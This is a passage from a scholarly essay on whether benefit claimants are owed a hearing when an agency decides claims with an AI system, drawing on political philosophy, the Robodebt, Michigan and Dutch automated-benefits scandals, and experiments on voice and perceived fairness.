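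His first reply is strong against a system that makes thousands of errors, but it weakens as the errors disappear. The second is harder to assess, because whether a rational person would insist on participation depends on how much she already cares about it. Solum makes the same point against critics who use imaginary agreements to argue that people would give participation up. But claimants don't usually have to choose between an accurate system and a hearing. If the agency can offer both, it is hard to see why someone should accept a wrong refusal merely because the system seldom makes one. Accuracy and a hearing seriously conflict only where hearings would be ruinously expensive or would make decisions worse overall. In those cases, it is difficult to defend always putting participation first to the people who would lose their benefits as a result.

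The argument from error doesn't apply to a system that never makes mistakes, but Solum thinks participation matters even then. He imagines a secret criminal court, named Star Chamber after the old English tribunal, that is perfectly accurate and completely excludes the defendant. He still finds it unfair, and in some ways more horrifying if the defendant may watch but must stay silent. Many people will share this reaction, but it fits awkwardly with his view that participation must be able to affect the result. If the defendant's words changed a perfect court's verdict, they would make it wrong. The reaction may be about dignity instead, which would return us to Dworkin's challenge. No agency will ever have a perfect system, so this difficulty matters more for the theory than for decisions about anyone's benefits.

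The right Solum defends belongs to individuals, so consulting disability groups would not satisfy it. The law professor Owen Fiss had argued that the Constitution guarantees adequate representation of every interest rather than a day in court for every person. Solum replies that interests matter only because the people who have them matter, and people speak for themselves. He imagines a court that makes a competent adult accept a guardian to argue her case. The guardian argues it well, but the woman loses and knows that the court has made a mistake. Solum thinks she could reasonably deny that the proceeding was legitimate. Presumably, so could a claimant whose agency assigned her a very able AI advocate and wouldn't let her speak.

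A machine might meet all of Solum's conditions if it could take in a claimant's evidence, respond to her arguments and give its real reasons. The agency's present system meets none of them because of how the agency designed it. Arguments that a rule is unjust, or that a case deserves an exception, would be especially hard to accommodate. Solum thinks people have an interest in making these arguments even if they have little hope of success. A machine that only applies the rule cannot act on them, so the agency would have to send them to somebody with the power to do so.

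### Living under other people's rules

A hearing about one person's claim doesn't change the definition of "unable to work". Bone uses this fact against the argument from dignity. A state can set the driving age at sixteen without giving every fifteen-year-old a hearing, so respect for persons can't always require one. Solum answers that the right to participate means a hearing when an authority decides a case, and a vote and freedom of speech when it makes a law. He regards even good laws as illegitimate if an unelected ruler makes them.

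The same value may not support both forms. Gardner (2010), in *The Dignity of Voters*, objects to treating voters as having the dignity that every human being has. He argues that for some purposes voters are more like officials carrying out a public duty, and that their claims to dignity as voters are much weaker or don't exist. If he is right, someone who wants disabled people to have a say over the rules needs an argument other than Waldron's.

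Equality is the reason usually given for why people are owed a hearing, but equal treatment is too weak a reason, because an agency that hears nobody treats all its claimants equally. Redish and Marshall quote Mashaw's remark that giving everyone the procedure K. gets in Kafka's *The Trial* would also be equal. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Christiano instead mean equality between the people who make decisions and the people who live under them.

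Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023) that democracy is justified by people's claim not to stand below anyone else. On this view, the wise ruler who never listens makes her subjects her inferiors, because she has power over them that they don't have over her. If she held audiences every morning, her subjects could petition her, but they would still lack an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that govern them all.

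Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from disagreement. People have different interests and experiences, they make mistakes about justice, and their mistakes tend to favour people like themselves. Someone who imposes her own view of justice may sincerely give everybody's interests equal weight, but others have good reason to doubt it. Christiano thinks people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, and that under these conditions they can see this through having an equal say in making its rules.

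This gives him an answer to the instrumentalist, who might claim that a ruler treats people as equals by making decisions that are equally good for everyone. Even if she succeeds, her subjects have only her word for it. The officials are in a similar position when they decide how many undeserving claimants the agency should pay to avoid refusing a deserving one. They might choose well, but a disabled person has no particular reason to assume that healthy officials see the matter as she would. Kolodny's answer is simpler and probably more vulnerable. He can say that the ruler still stands above her subjects, but an instrumentalist such as Arneson will ask why standing matters so much if everyone's life goes better.

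Both arguments support a collective say, but neither leads directly to a hearing for each claimant. If an elected legislature sets the rules and can change them, the agency could decide claims on written evidence alone without making anyone a subordinate in Kolodny's sense. A hearing before an official with wide discretion might even make a claimant more dependent on that official's goodwill. A hearing and a collective say also differ in who can waive them. A claimant can give up her own hearing, and a citizen can choose not to vote, but she can't waive her neighbours' claim to an equal say. A majority that gave an expert body or an AI system permanent control of the rules would be giving away a say that also belonged to other people.

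On Kolodny's view, people object to being inferior to other people. Unless an AI system is a kind of person, nobody can be its social inferior, so any objection must be to the people who choose its aims and can change them. If a system set the rules by itself and nobody could influence it, no person would stand above any other, and Kolodny's objection would seem to disappear. Yet many people would find that arrangement worse than the wise ruler. Christiano can explain more of their unease, since they would have no way to correct the system's mistakes or to see that it treated them as equals. Some of the unease may come from wanting to govern themselves, which is separate from a concern for equality.

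The philosopher Seth Lazar applies related ideas to AI systems in use today. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that good results are not generally enough to justify new forms of power over people. Those who hold the power must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Members of the political community must be able to tell whether these conditions hold, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and the computational tools behind them.

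So Lazar's argument applies to AI through the people who deploy it. Under it, an agency would owe something like the revelation that Redish and Marshall treated as a possible exception, but would owe it to the public as well as to the person it refused. An instrumentalist might propose publishing the error rates instead. These would show how often the system was right by the agency's own standard, but not whether the officials who chose that standard had the authority to do so, or whether the system was following the rules the legislature had passed. If the agency had bought a system whose refusals it couldn't explain, Lazar's objection would apply however few of them were wrong. Even a full public explanation would not give a refused claimant a chance to answer it, and to claim that chance she would have to rely on Waldron's argument or Solum's.

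## The view that only voice can show whether outcomes are good

The best argument for the agency's AI system is that it wrongly refuses only 2,000 people a year. A real agency would have to estimate that figure, probably by having experienced assessors decide a sample of refused claims again and counting how often they disagreed with the system. On a third view of voice, nobody should trust such a figure unless the people affected had a chance to speak.

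### Where an error rate comes from

The argument has five steps:

1. To claim that an authority's decisions are good, someone has to compare them with a record of the facts and with a target.
2. Somebody chose what goes into the record and what the target is.
3. The people affected know facts that are missing from the record, and some of them have reasonable objections to the target.
4. Unless those facts and objections can reach the authority, it can't tell whether its decisions are good or merely agree with its own files and aims.
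5. Its claim of good outcomes is therefore unverified, and an authority that bases its legitimacy on outcomes hasn't yet shown that it has any.

If a claimant's last medical examination fell in an unusually good month, the system may refuse her because of the examination report. An assessor who checks the refusal against the same report will agree with it, so the agency will count her among the 48,000 people it correctly refused. If one in ten of those people would qualify on facts that aren't in the files, the system wrongly refuses 6,800 people, not 2,000.

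Caseworkers who use the same files make the same hidden mistakes, so the system may still be better by a similar margin. But hidden mistakes affect whether hearings are worth their cost. If hearings still catch half of the errors, the cost of each correction falls from $15,000 to about $4,400, and an agency that values a correction at $10,000 should keep the hearings it was about to drop.

The third step combines two problems, missing facts and disputed aims, that need different remedies. The number of days a month a woman can't get out of bed is a fact. The agency could learn it from her, but also from her doctor, a symptom diary or perhaps a fitness tracker. Better measurement reduces the problem of missing facts and might one day nearly remove it. Whether ten such days a month should count as being unable to work is a question about aims, which even a perfect record of her days in bed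 wouldn't settle.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if the agency did confirm its figures, the political philosopher David Estlund would deny that this was enough to give it authority. Defenders of epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most, argue that some political decisions are better than others, that some people are better at identifying the better ones, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts that some people know better but rejects the conclusion, asking the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, nobody has legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He uses "qualified" as a deliberately bland substitute for "reasonable".

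People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and they can suspect that even real experts have biases nobody has noticed. A claimant could likewise doubt that agreement with the agency's own assessors is the right test of the AI system, and suspect that the people who built it overlooked something because they have never lived with chronic pain.

Estlund's requirement is about what people could accept, though, and it doesn't oblige anyone to ask them. An agency might satisfy it by thinking carefully about possible objections. But according to the epistemic argument, an agency that only imagines objections will probably miss some important ones.

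In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that even if restricting the vote violates the requirement, universal suffrage is more unjust because it subjects people to incompetent decisions. Someone could likewise accept that claimants have a qualified objection to the AI system and still prefer it to caseworkers who wrongly refuse four times as many people.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher extends Estlund's worry from experts to software. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. He argues that procedures are legitimate only if people can participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. He compares the situation to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods wherever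 there is shelf space. The warehouse runs efficiently, but the workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors that produce a system's better results, not just know that the results are better. This is a claim about what citizens are owed, and someone who cares only about outcomes can reject it. Such a person would find it harder to dismiss his other point, that people may adopt a system because it performs better, then lose sight of the conditions that made it better while continuing to defer to it. For instance, if employers changed how they recorded sick leave, an agency that had tested its system five years earlier might have nobody left who would notice.

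He thinks governments have to weigh the loss of participation and understanding against the benefits of such systems. The systems can help to catch tax evaders, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials, so he doesn't conclude that governments should give them up.

### Robodebt

Danaher worried most about systems too complex for anyone to follow, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began reclaiming welfare payments in 2015, relied on simple division. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times in *Report* (2023), the scheme took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across fortnights, and raised a debt wherever the average was too high for the benefit a person had received. But the law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

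A man might earn $26,000 in thirteen fortnights of casual work and nothing in the next thirteen, when he claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging his income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to owe money for the months he was out of work.

The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. It now planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and was confident in the results. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials disclosed that about 80 per cent of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. But the 80 per cent figure didn't show that the system was accurate either, because debts based on averaging were counted as real.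 By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

Recipients knew which weeks they had worked, but many couldn't prove it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and the scheme went back about five years. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but recalculated debts in the cases it lost and kept averaging in the rest. The Canberra Times reports that the Commission found 431 tribunal cases that rejected averaged debts as unproven and 114 that accepted averaging. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients couldn't rely on them.

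Two recipients took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's chief legal adviser then concluded that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, almost three years after the welfare council's letter, the government stopped raising debts based only on averages. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.75 billion. In 2025 it agreed to a settlement, subject to court approval. The New Daily's *Robodebt compensation is a win for victims* (2025) puts the settlement at $548 million, including costs, for more than 433,000 people.

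So the objectors did have a voice of sorts. The department's staff asked them by letter to explain the discrepancy, and the tribunal heard those who appealed and often agreed with them. But a ruling about one person's payslips did not change the rule the department applied to everyone else. Government lawyers also knew about the problem, and had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

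### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had committed fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The state meant it to "increase timeliness and quality", according to a court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, published on Justia. The system sent questionnaires to people it flagged, and if they didn't reply, it found them guilty of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, with ten days to answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

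Fraud requires intent. Claimants knew what they had intended, but wage records couldn't show it. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency had reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by computer alone. Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat.

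The agency also reversed 44 per cent of the findings that the computer had referred to an investigator. That rate is much lower, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. It is still very high for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that human oversight is a weak substitute for hearing from the accused.

Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. The state auditor found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency also eventually reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so treating silence as a sign of guilt would have been wrong most of the time.

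The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, and a settlement in a federal lawsuit made the change formal in February 2017. The agency finished reviewing old cases in August 2017, almost four years after the first of them, and began refunding $20.8 million. It thanked Congressman Sander Levin and the state legislature, among others, for drawing attention to the problem.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

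The Dutch scandal is more about aims. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. A risk model helped to select applications for checking, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. But much of the harm came from what happened after selection. Officials believed the law was all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't show that she had paid her full share of the fees might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

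Many parents knew that they had used the childcare and paid for nearly all of it. They objected and went to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, in a case that began in 2014. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament continued to press the issue. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

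More accurate records would have helped some of these parents. But where a parent really had underpaid by a small amount, the dispute was about how severely the state should punish her for it. Judges could accept every fact she gave them and still apply the same rule.

### What bad systems can prove

All three authorities made bad decisions, so their failures support using voice as a check on error, but they don't prove that an agency whose outcomes really are good needs it. The sample is also skewed, because governments set up royal commissions to investigate automated systems that fail, not those that pay the right people.

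A defender of the epistemic view can answer that the Australian department would have seen much the same evidence if it had been right. It had a reassuring statistic and, from April 2017, a favourable report from the Commonwealth Ombudsman. An agency with good outcomes therefore also has reason to want a check, because it doesn't yet know that its outcomes are good. This is a fair reply, but it makes voice a safeguard against undetected mistakes, which is less valuable to an agency that has other ways of finding them.

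### Audits and evaluators

A random audit is the most obvious alternative. Suppose the agency picks 1,000 of its 50,000 refusals and pays $2,000 to investigate each one thoroughly. If 4 per cent of refusals are wrong, the audit should find about 40 errors, which would imply a yearly total of roughly 1,400 to 2,600. The audit would cost $2 million, against $15 million for hearing everyone. It would also include people who never complain, and the Michigan figures suggest there may be a great many of them.

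An audit can miss wrong decisions if the auditors look only at the files. Partway through its review, Michigan's agency published the reasons for 6,872 reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. An auditor who understood the problem could have found those cases without speaking to any claimants. But in 15 per cent, the agency reversed its finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new, and an audit of the files alone would have missed these.

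Auditors could interview the 1,000 people in their sample, but they would then be relying on voice. The interviews may be enough to estimate an error rate but not to correct the errors, since the audit would identify only 40 of the 2,000 wrongly refused claimants and leave the rest without their money. The audit could also overlook a small group. If people with a rare condition made up 1 per cent of refusals, the sample would include about ten of them, too few to show reliably that the system was failing them.

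Independent evaluators can look at a whole scheme, but they often depend on the authority for information. The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Robodebt raised accurate debts on the information available. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from his office and then given a false explanation of it, and ministers cited his report for years to defend the scheme. Michigan's auditor did better, but the 8 per cent figure existed only because some claimants had appealed.

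The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a clear way for the people affected to seek review, publication of important tribunal rulings, and consultation with welfare groups before changes to the social security system.

The claim that only voice can show whether outcomes are good is too strong when the problem is missing facts, because voice is one good source of facts among several. The claim is more defensible when the aims are disputed. An auditor can report how often the system departs from the agency's definition of "unable to work", but cannot test whether the definition is right. An evaluator could survey disabled people about what the definition should be, but that would be consultation, which is a form of voice.

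## Do people value a say apart from what it gets them?

If the instrumental account is right, a claimant should lose interest in describing her back pain once she learns that doing so can't change the decision, whereas on the group-value account she would still want the agency to ask. Real hearings are poor tests of the two accounts because people who speak at them usually also have some chance of influencing the result.

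The psychologist Robert Folger brought the word "voice" into research on fairness with *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977). He took it from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had used it for complaining to an organisation instead of leaving it. Folger studied how people's sense of getting less than they deserve is affected by the combination of having a say and seeing their treatment improve. Psychologists have since run many experiments comparing people who could speak with people who couldn't. But anyone who speaks before a decision may hope to influence it, so a simple comparison can't separate the value of speaking from the value of that hope.

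### Speaking too late

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which they set a work goal for each of 179 male undergraduates. Some students could give their views before the experimenters settled the goal, some could do so only afterwards, when they had no hope of influencing it, and the rest could not give their views at all. Everyone received the same goal.

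The students then rated how fair the procedure was. Those who spoke beforehand rated it highest, followed by those who spoke afterwards, and those who never spoke rated it lowest.

The late speakers gave higher ratings than the students who never spoke, even though the experimenters had already settled the goal and the late speakers couldn't change it. If people valued voice only for its influence, the two groups' ratings should have matched. The late speakers' ratings were still lower than the early speakers', so the chance of influence seems to matter to people as well.

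This comparison assumes that people who spoke after the decision knew they could no longer affect it, but some may not have. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) cite other research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect it.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley therefore adjusted for perceived control, in effect comparing students who felt equally in control. Perceived control accounted for some, but not all, of the effect of voice on fairness ratings.

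The adjustment may go too far, though. The students reported their own sense of control, and those who felt that the experimenter had treated them with respect may have reported more control for that reason. If so, adjusting for perceived control also removes some of the effect that the experimenters wanted to isolate, and the part of the effect that has nothing to do with influence may be larger than the adjustment suggests.

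The early speakers may have given higher ratings than the late speakers partly because they were pleased that speaking seemed to have got them a lower goal. They heard a tentative goal, gave their views and then saw the experimenters lower it to the goal that everyone else had. If the goal had stayed where it was, some of them might even have resented being asked. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between late speakers and silent students, which is the best evidence in the experiment that people value voice for its own sake.

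Even that comparison doesn't fully apply to the agency. The students had no particular reason to think about future dealings with the experimenters, but a claimant who complains after a refusal may expect to apply again next year and may hope that officials will remember what she told them. Speaking after the decision can therefore have some instrumental value for her, even if it had none for the students.

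### Hoping to win

A sense of control is also only loosely related to the expectation of a better outcome, which is what Thibaut and Walker had in mind. Hildreth and colleagues measured that expectation directly and, as far as they know, were the first to do so.

In their first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to list as many uses as they could for a cardboard box. The more creative half would win $5. Some of the students could then write why the judge should consider their ideas creative. The experimenters told the others that they normally asked for this explanation but had decided to skip it, and had them write about their home towns instead. The students estimated their chances of winning and rated the procedure before they learned the results.

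Those who could explain their ideas were clearly more confident of winning. For the group as a whole, this extra confidence was mistaken, since only half of the students could win however many explained their ideas. People often make this mistake. In an earlier study by other psychologists, students gave themselves a 70 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about television comedies, but only a 6 per cent chance if the quiz was about the plants of the Amazon. They forgot that their opponent would find the quiz as easy or hard as they did.

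Thibaut and Walker were therefore right that voice raises people's hopes, but their account seems incomplete, because these hopes apparently don't explain why people with voice think the procedure is fairer. Students who could explain their ideas rated it fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But there was almost no correlation between how strongly a student expected to win and how fair he or she thought the procedure was.

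Hildreth and colleagues looked for the other route in a second experiment with 355 people, this time also asking how valued the experience had made participants feel and whether the experimenter cared about their well-being. They added a third group, who wrote about their home towns without being told that anyone got to explain their ideas.

| | Fairness of procedure (1–8) | Feeling valued (1–8) |
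|---|---|---|
| Could explain their ideas | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Never heard of the possibility | 6.28 | 5.49 |
| Heard that the experimenter was skipping it | 6.09 | 5.23 |

Feeling valued helped explain why people with a voice gave higher fairness ratings than people the experimenter had openly passed over, which fits the group-value account well. But it didn't reliably explain the difference between people with a voice and people who had never heard that having one was possible.

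This matters for a system that never asks people for their views. A claimant who knows that the agency used to interview people may feel snubbed when it doesn't interview them. Someone who applies through a website and gets an answer a minute later may not expect an interview or miss having one. Hildreth and colleagues suspect that not being asked does more damage where people expect a say. Many people probably do expect one when an official body is judging their health, but expectations can change. If an agency stopped hearing claimants, fewer of them might mind after some years, but it would be odd to conclude that the agency therefore owed them less.

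The effects in both experiments were small. Voice explained about 3 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings. The researchers measured how valued people felt but didn't vary it. People who felt valued tended strongly to think the procedure fair, so the two ratings may partly reflect one general impression of the experimenter.

### Money for the listener

Giving someone a higher fairness rating costs nothing. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* (2017), Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska tested whether people would spend money on someone who had heard them.

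Each group in the experiment had three participants. Two earned €10 between them by counting zeros on a screen, and one of them did three times as much work as the other, at a higher rate of pay. The third received a flat €5 and had to divide the €10 fairly between the other two. This decision-maker had nothing to gain from any particular split, much like a judge or a benefits official.

In one version of the experiment, nobody could communicate with the decision-maker. In a second, the harder-working player first stated which split they considered fair. In a third, that player could also add a written message of up to 800 characters. The harder-working player then unexpectedly received another €5 and could give any part of it to the decision-maker. They didn't yet know the actual split, so they had to name a gift for each of the 21 possible splits.

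The average gift was €0.52 without voice, €1.05 when the player had stated a figure, and €0.91 when the player had also been able to write a message, so the option to write a message did not increase gifts further. Players with voice gave more at almost every split that could reasonably be called fair, and at some that left them with less than half of the money. The difference was no longer reliable when they received less than a quarter.

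These players don't seem to have paid for voice because they expected it to bring them more money. They felt they had influenced the decision, but they expected to receive about 61 per cent of the money, whereas players without voice expected about 67 per cent. That is the reverse of what Hildreth and colleagues found, although the difference was too small to be sure of. The decision-makers awarded less to players who had spoken than to players who hadn't.

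Kleine and colleagues are cautious in interpreting their findings, which count against the strong view that people appreciate voice only when it brings them a good result. They didn't set out to separate the instrumental account from its rivals, and their findings also fit a milder version of it, on which people value the chance to influence a decision even if the chance comes to nothing.

The researchers also tested whether speaking simply put people in a generous mood. In two further treatments, the gift went to a charity instead of the decision-maker, and players with a voice gave about as much as players without one. So voice seems to have improved people's attitude to the particular person who heard them.

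Two details make the experiment less conclusive. In the charity treatments, voice didn't reliably raise fairness ratings either, although the procedure up to that point was the same. In the main experiment, the whole increase in gifts came from women. Their average gift more than doubled when they had voice, whereas men gave about €0.50 in every version. Kleine and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, and only 49 women and 39 men made gifts, so it could be due to chance. It also fits poorly with the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which all the participants were men and still rated voice as fairer. Perhaps men notice that a procedure is fair but don't want to give more money in return.

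### Getting a decision accepted

An agency may care more about whether claimants accept its decisions than whether they like its procedure. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that fair procedures do very little to make people accept decisions they dislike. They base this on 27 experiments in Sweden and another that checked the results.

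Eighteen of the 27 used vignettes, or descriptions of imaginary decisions. In most of these, participants read about a proposal to ban religious symbols from local schools and said whether they supported it. They then learned what the decision was and whether voters, councillors or expert officials had made it. This let the researchers separate the winners, who got the decision they wanted, from the losers, who did not.

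The other nine took place in high-school classes. The researchers gave each class an average of about $290, which it could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. They varied how the decision was made, for instance by having the class vote or leaving the choice to an expert. In all 27 experiments, participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

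Esaiasson and his co-authors treat acceptance of a decision as the result of two influences, the procedure and the outcome. A good procedure can make people think the process was fair, and people who think so are more willing to accept the decision. Outcome favourability, or getting the result one wanted, can increase acceptance directly. It can also make people think better of the procedure, since people who win tend to approve of how they won. To find the total effect of a procedure, the researchers multiplied its effect on perceived fairness by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, then added any direct effect. They calculated the total effect of outcome favourability in the same way.

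One of the vignette experiments involved 312 adults at Gothenburg's central station and compared a referendum with a decision by experts. If every scale runs from 0 to 1, the sums are:

Referendum instead of experts: (0.285 × 0.378) − 0.011 = 0.097

Preferred outcome instead of the other one: (0.196 × 0.378) + 0.323 = 0.397

Winning therefore moved people about four times as far towards acceptance as a referendum did.

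The other experiments gave similar results. The total effect of winning was statistically significant in all 27 and ranged from 0.113 to 0.526. The total effect of the procedure was significant in only seven and never exceeded 0.175. In the final check, 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes considered a local ban on begging, then a live political controversy. Winning had an effect of 0.416. Deciding by referendum instead of by council had an effect of 0.024, too small to distinguish from zero.

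These results help explain why procedures came to be seen as so important for acceptance. In every experiment, people who thought the process fair were more willing to accept the decision. But in 25 of the 27 experiments, people also thought the process fairer when they had won, and this effect was often as large as that of the procedure itself. A researcher who only surveyed people afterwards would see the strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance, and might infer that better procedures would increase acceptance without accounting for the effect of winning. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009, they found only 52 that had experimentally varied the actual procedure, and only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

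That is a serious criticism of the field, but it has limited bearing on voice because most of the 27 experiments varied who made the decision or how people voted. Only two varied whether people could speak before the decision, and both took place in school classes.

| Who decided | Effect of voice on felt fairness | Total effect of voice on acceptance | Total effect of winning on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
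| An expert | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| The class, by vote | −0.038 | 0.014 | 0.364 |

When an expert decided, students who had been able to discuss the proposal thought the process was fairer, but they were hardly more willing to accept the result. When the class voted, discussion didn't make the process seem fairer either, perhaps because the students already controlled the decision. A benefits agency is more like the first case, which suggests that hearings may do little to help people accept refusals.

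But these two experiments had only 118 and 96 participants, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one procedure or the other, which makes the estimates less precise. Either experiment could easily have missed an effect of nearly 0.1, about the size of the referendum's effect at Gothenburg station.

The two kinds of effect are also hard to compare, because winning and losing are the best and worst outcomes a participant could get, while a referendum and a council decision are both respectable democratic procedures and there are far worse ones. In one of the classroom experiments, the experimenters made students vote again because they had chosen the "wrong" option. Avoiding this abuse had an effect of 0.135, more than half the effect of winning. People disagree about whether refusing to hear somebody about her own illness is more like choosing a council over a referendum or more like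 rigging a vote.

Finally, these were policy decisions, which affect many people at once. When a student loses an argument about a party, no one has judged her personally. Esaiasson and colleagues warn against generalising between policy decisions and decisions about individuals, and they leave open whether procedures matter more when an official decides about one person. But they add that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found that outcomes mattered far more than procedures. The psychologists who ran those experiments paid little attention to this result because they had varied the outcome mainly as background.

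### Accepting a decision and supporting an authority

In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen reports the same pattern in two survey experiments with members of the general public. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the idea that citizens want as little as possible to do with making political decisions.

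A Portuguese experiment had nearly the opposite result. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, closely followed the Swedish design but asked participants how satisfied they were with the city council instead of how willing they were to accept the decision. Participants imagined that their mayor could spend money either on restoring historic buildings or on making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility. In one version citizens could first give their opinions at a public meeting, and in another the mayor decided immediately in a closed meeting.

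On a standardised scale, voice had a total effect of 0.42 on satisfaction, and getting the preferred outcome had an effect of 0.20. Voice also had the larger effect on whether people felt more willing to vote for the mayor.

The sample was weak because Magalhães and Abril recruited people through social networks, and only 248 of them were in the comparison that involved voice. The stakes were also low. Both projects would do some good, as they point out, so people who didn't get their choice had little to be upset about. A claimant who loses the money she lives on has far more at stake, and her view of the agency may depend much more on the result.

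Still, the change of question could explain much of the difference. Someone can think a decision is wrong and intend to fight it, but still believe that the body that made it is decent. Perceived legitimacy is a belief about the authority, so a study of whether people support the authority may be a better guide to it than a study of whether they accept a particular decision. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in the long run even if they don't make people accept a given policy.

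### When people lose

An average effect can hide large differences between winners and losers. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed results from 45 independent samples in *An integrative framework* and found that a procedure's fairness affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad.

Suppose claimants rate the agency from 1 to 7. Those who win might give it 6 if it heard them and 5.5 if it didn't, while those who lose might give it 4 if it heard them and 2 if it didn't. Being heard then raises the rating by half a point among winners and by two points among losers. In the same made-up figures, losing lowers the rating by two points among people who had a hearing and by 3.5 points among those who didn't. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also found that outcomes mattered more to people when they thought the procedure unfair.

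*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994), one example of the research behind this claim, reports three studies of people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. People who thought the procedure unfair reacted worse the worse they thought the consequences were, but among those who thought it relatively fair, reactions were unrelated to how bad the consequences seemed.

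Folger proposed referent cognitions theory to explain this. People who lose ask themselves whether things could have gone differently, while people who win have little reason to ask. If the procedure was bad, a claimant who loses can easily imagine that a proper one would have given her the money, so she resents the agency. If the procedure was good, she finds it harder to imagine a better result that she should have had.

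A fair procedure may also hurt the person who loses. Brockner notes in *High procedural fairness* that a smaller group of studies found a different pattern when people were judging themselves rather than the authority. A claimant refused without a hearing can blame the agency. If the agency heard her out and still didn't believe her, she may find it harder not to take the refusal personally.

Brockner calls the main interaction "quite robust" and later described how researchers had extended it to new settings and new kinds of reaction. The more recent experiments on voice give it much less support. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for an interaction between felt fairness and outcomes and found none. Hildreth and colleagues found that voice significantly affected how losers felt about the experience but not how winners felt. This looks like the predicted pattern, but the difference in voice's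 effect between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Magalhães and Abril found a significant interaction when they varied how open the mayor was with information, but not when they varied voice. In the experiment by Kleine and colleagues, voice increased gifts most when the player got at least half of the money, roughly the reverse of the predicted pattern.

One possible reason is that much of the older work, like the research on job losses, relied on people's ratings of how fair a procedure was. Someone who feels badly treated may give low marks to the procedure, the outcome and the employer all at once, and such ratings make it hard to tell which judgment came first. Experiments that vary whether people can speak avoid this problem, but many are too small to detect an interaction, which takes far more participants than detecting a simple difference. There are few recent meta-analyses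 that might settle the question, and few direct replications of the late-voice experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley. The idea that voice matters most to people who lose is plausible, but the evidence for it is older and weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Accurate decisions still disappoint people

In all of this research, a good outcome is one the person wanted. By that measure, the agency's AI system is no better than the caseworkers, since it still refuses 50,000 people a year.

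If the interaction is real, a hearing would matter most to these 50,000 people, 48,000 of whom don't qualify. A competent hearing wouldn't get those 48,000 the money, so its value to them would have to be the kind that Lind, Kanfer and Earley found among students who spoke too late to change the decision. The claimants wouldn't see it that way, because most people who apply for a disability benefit presumably think they qualify, and those the system correctly refused may be just as sure of their case as those it wrongly refused.

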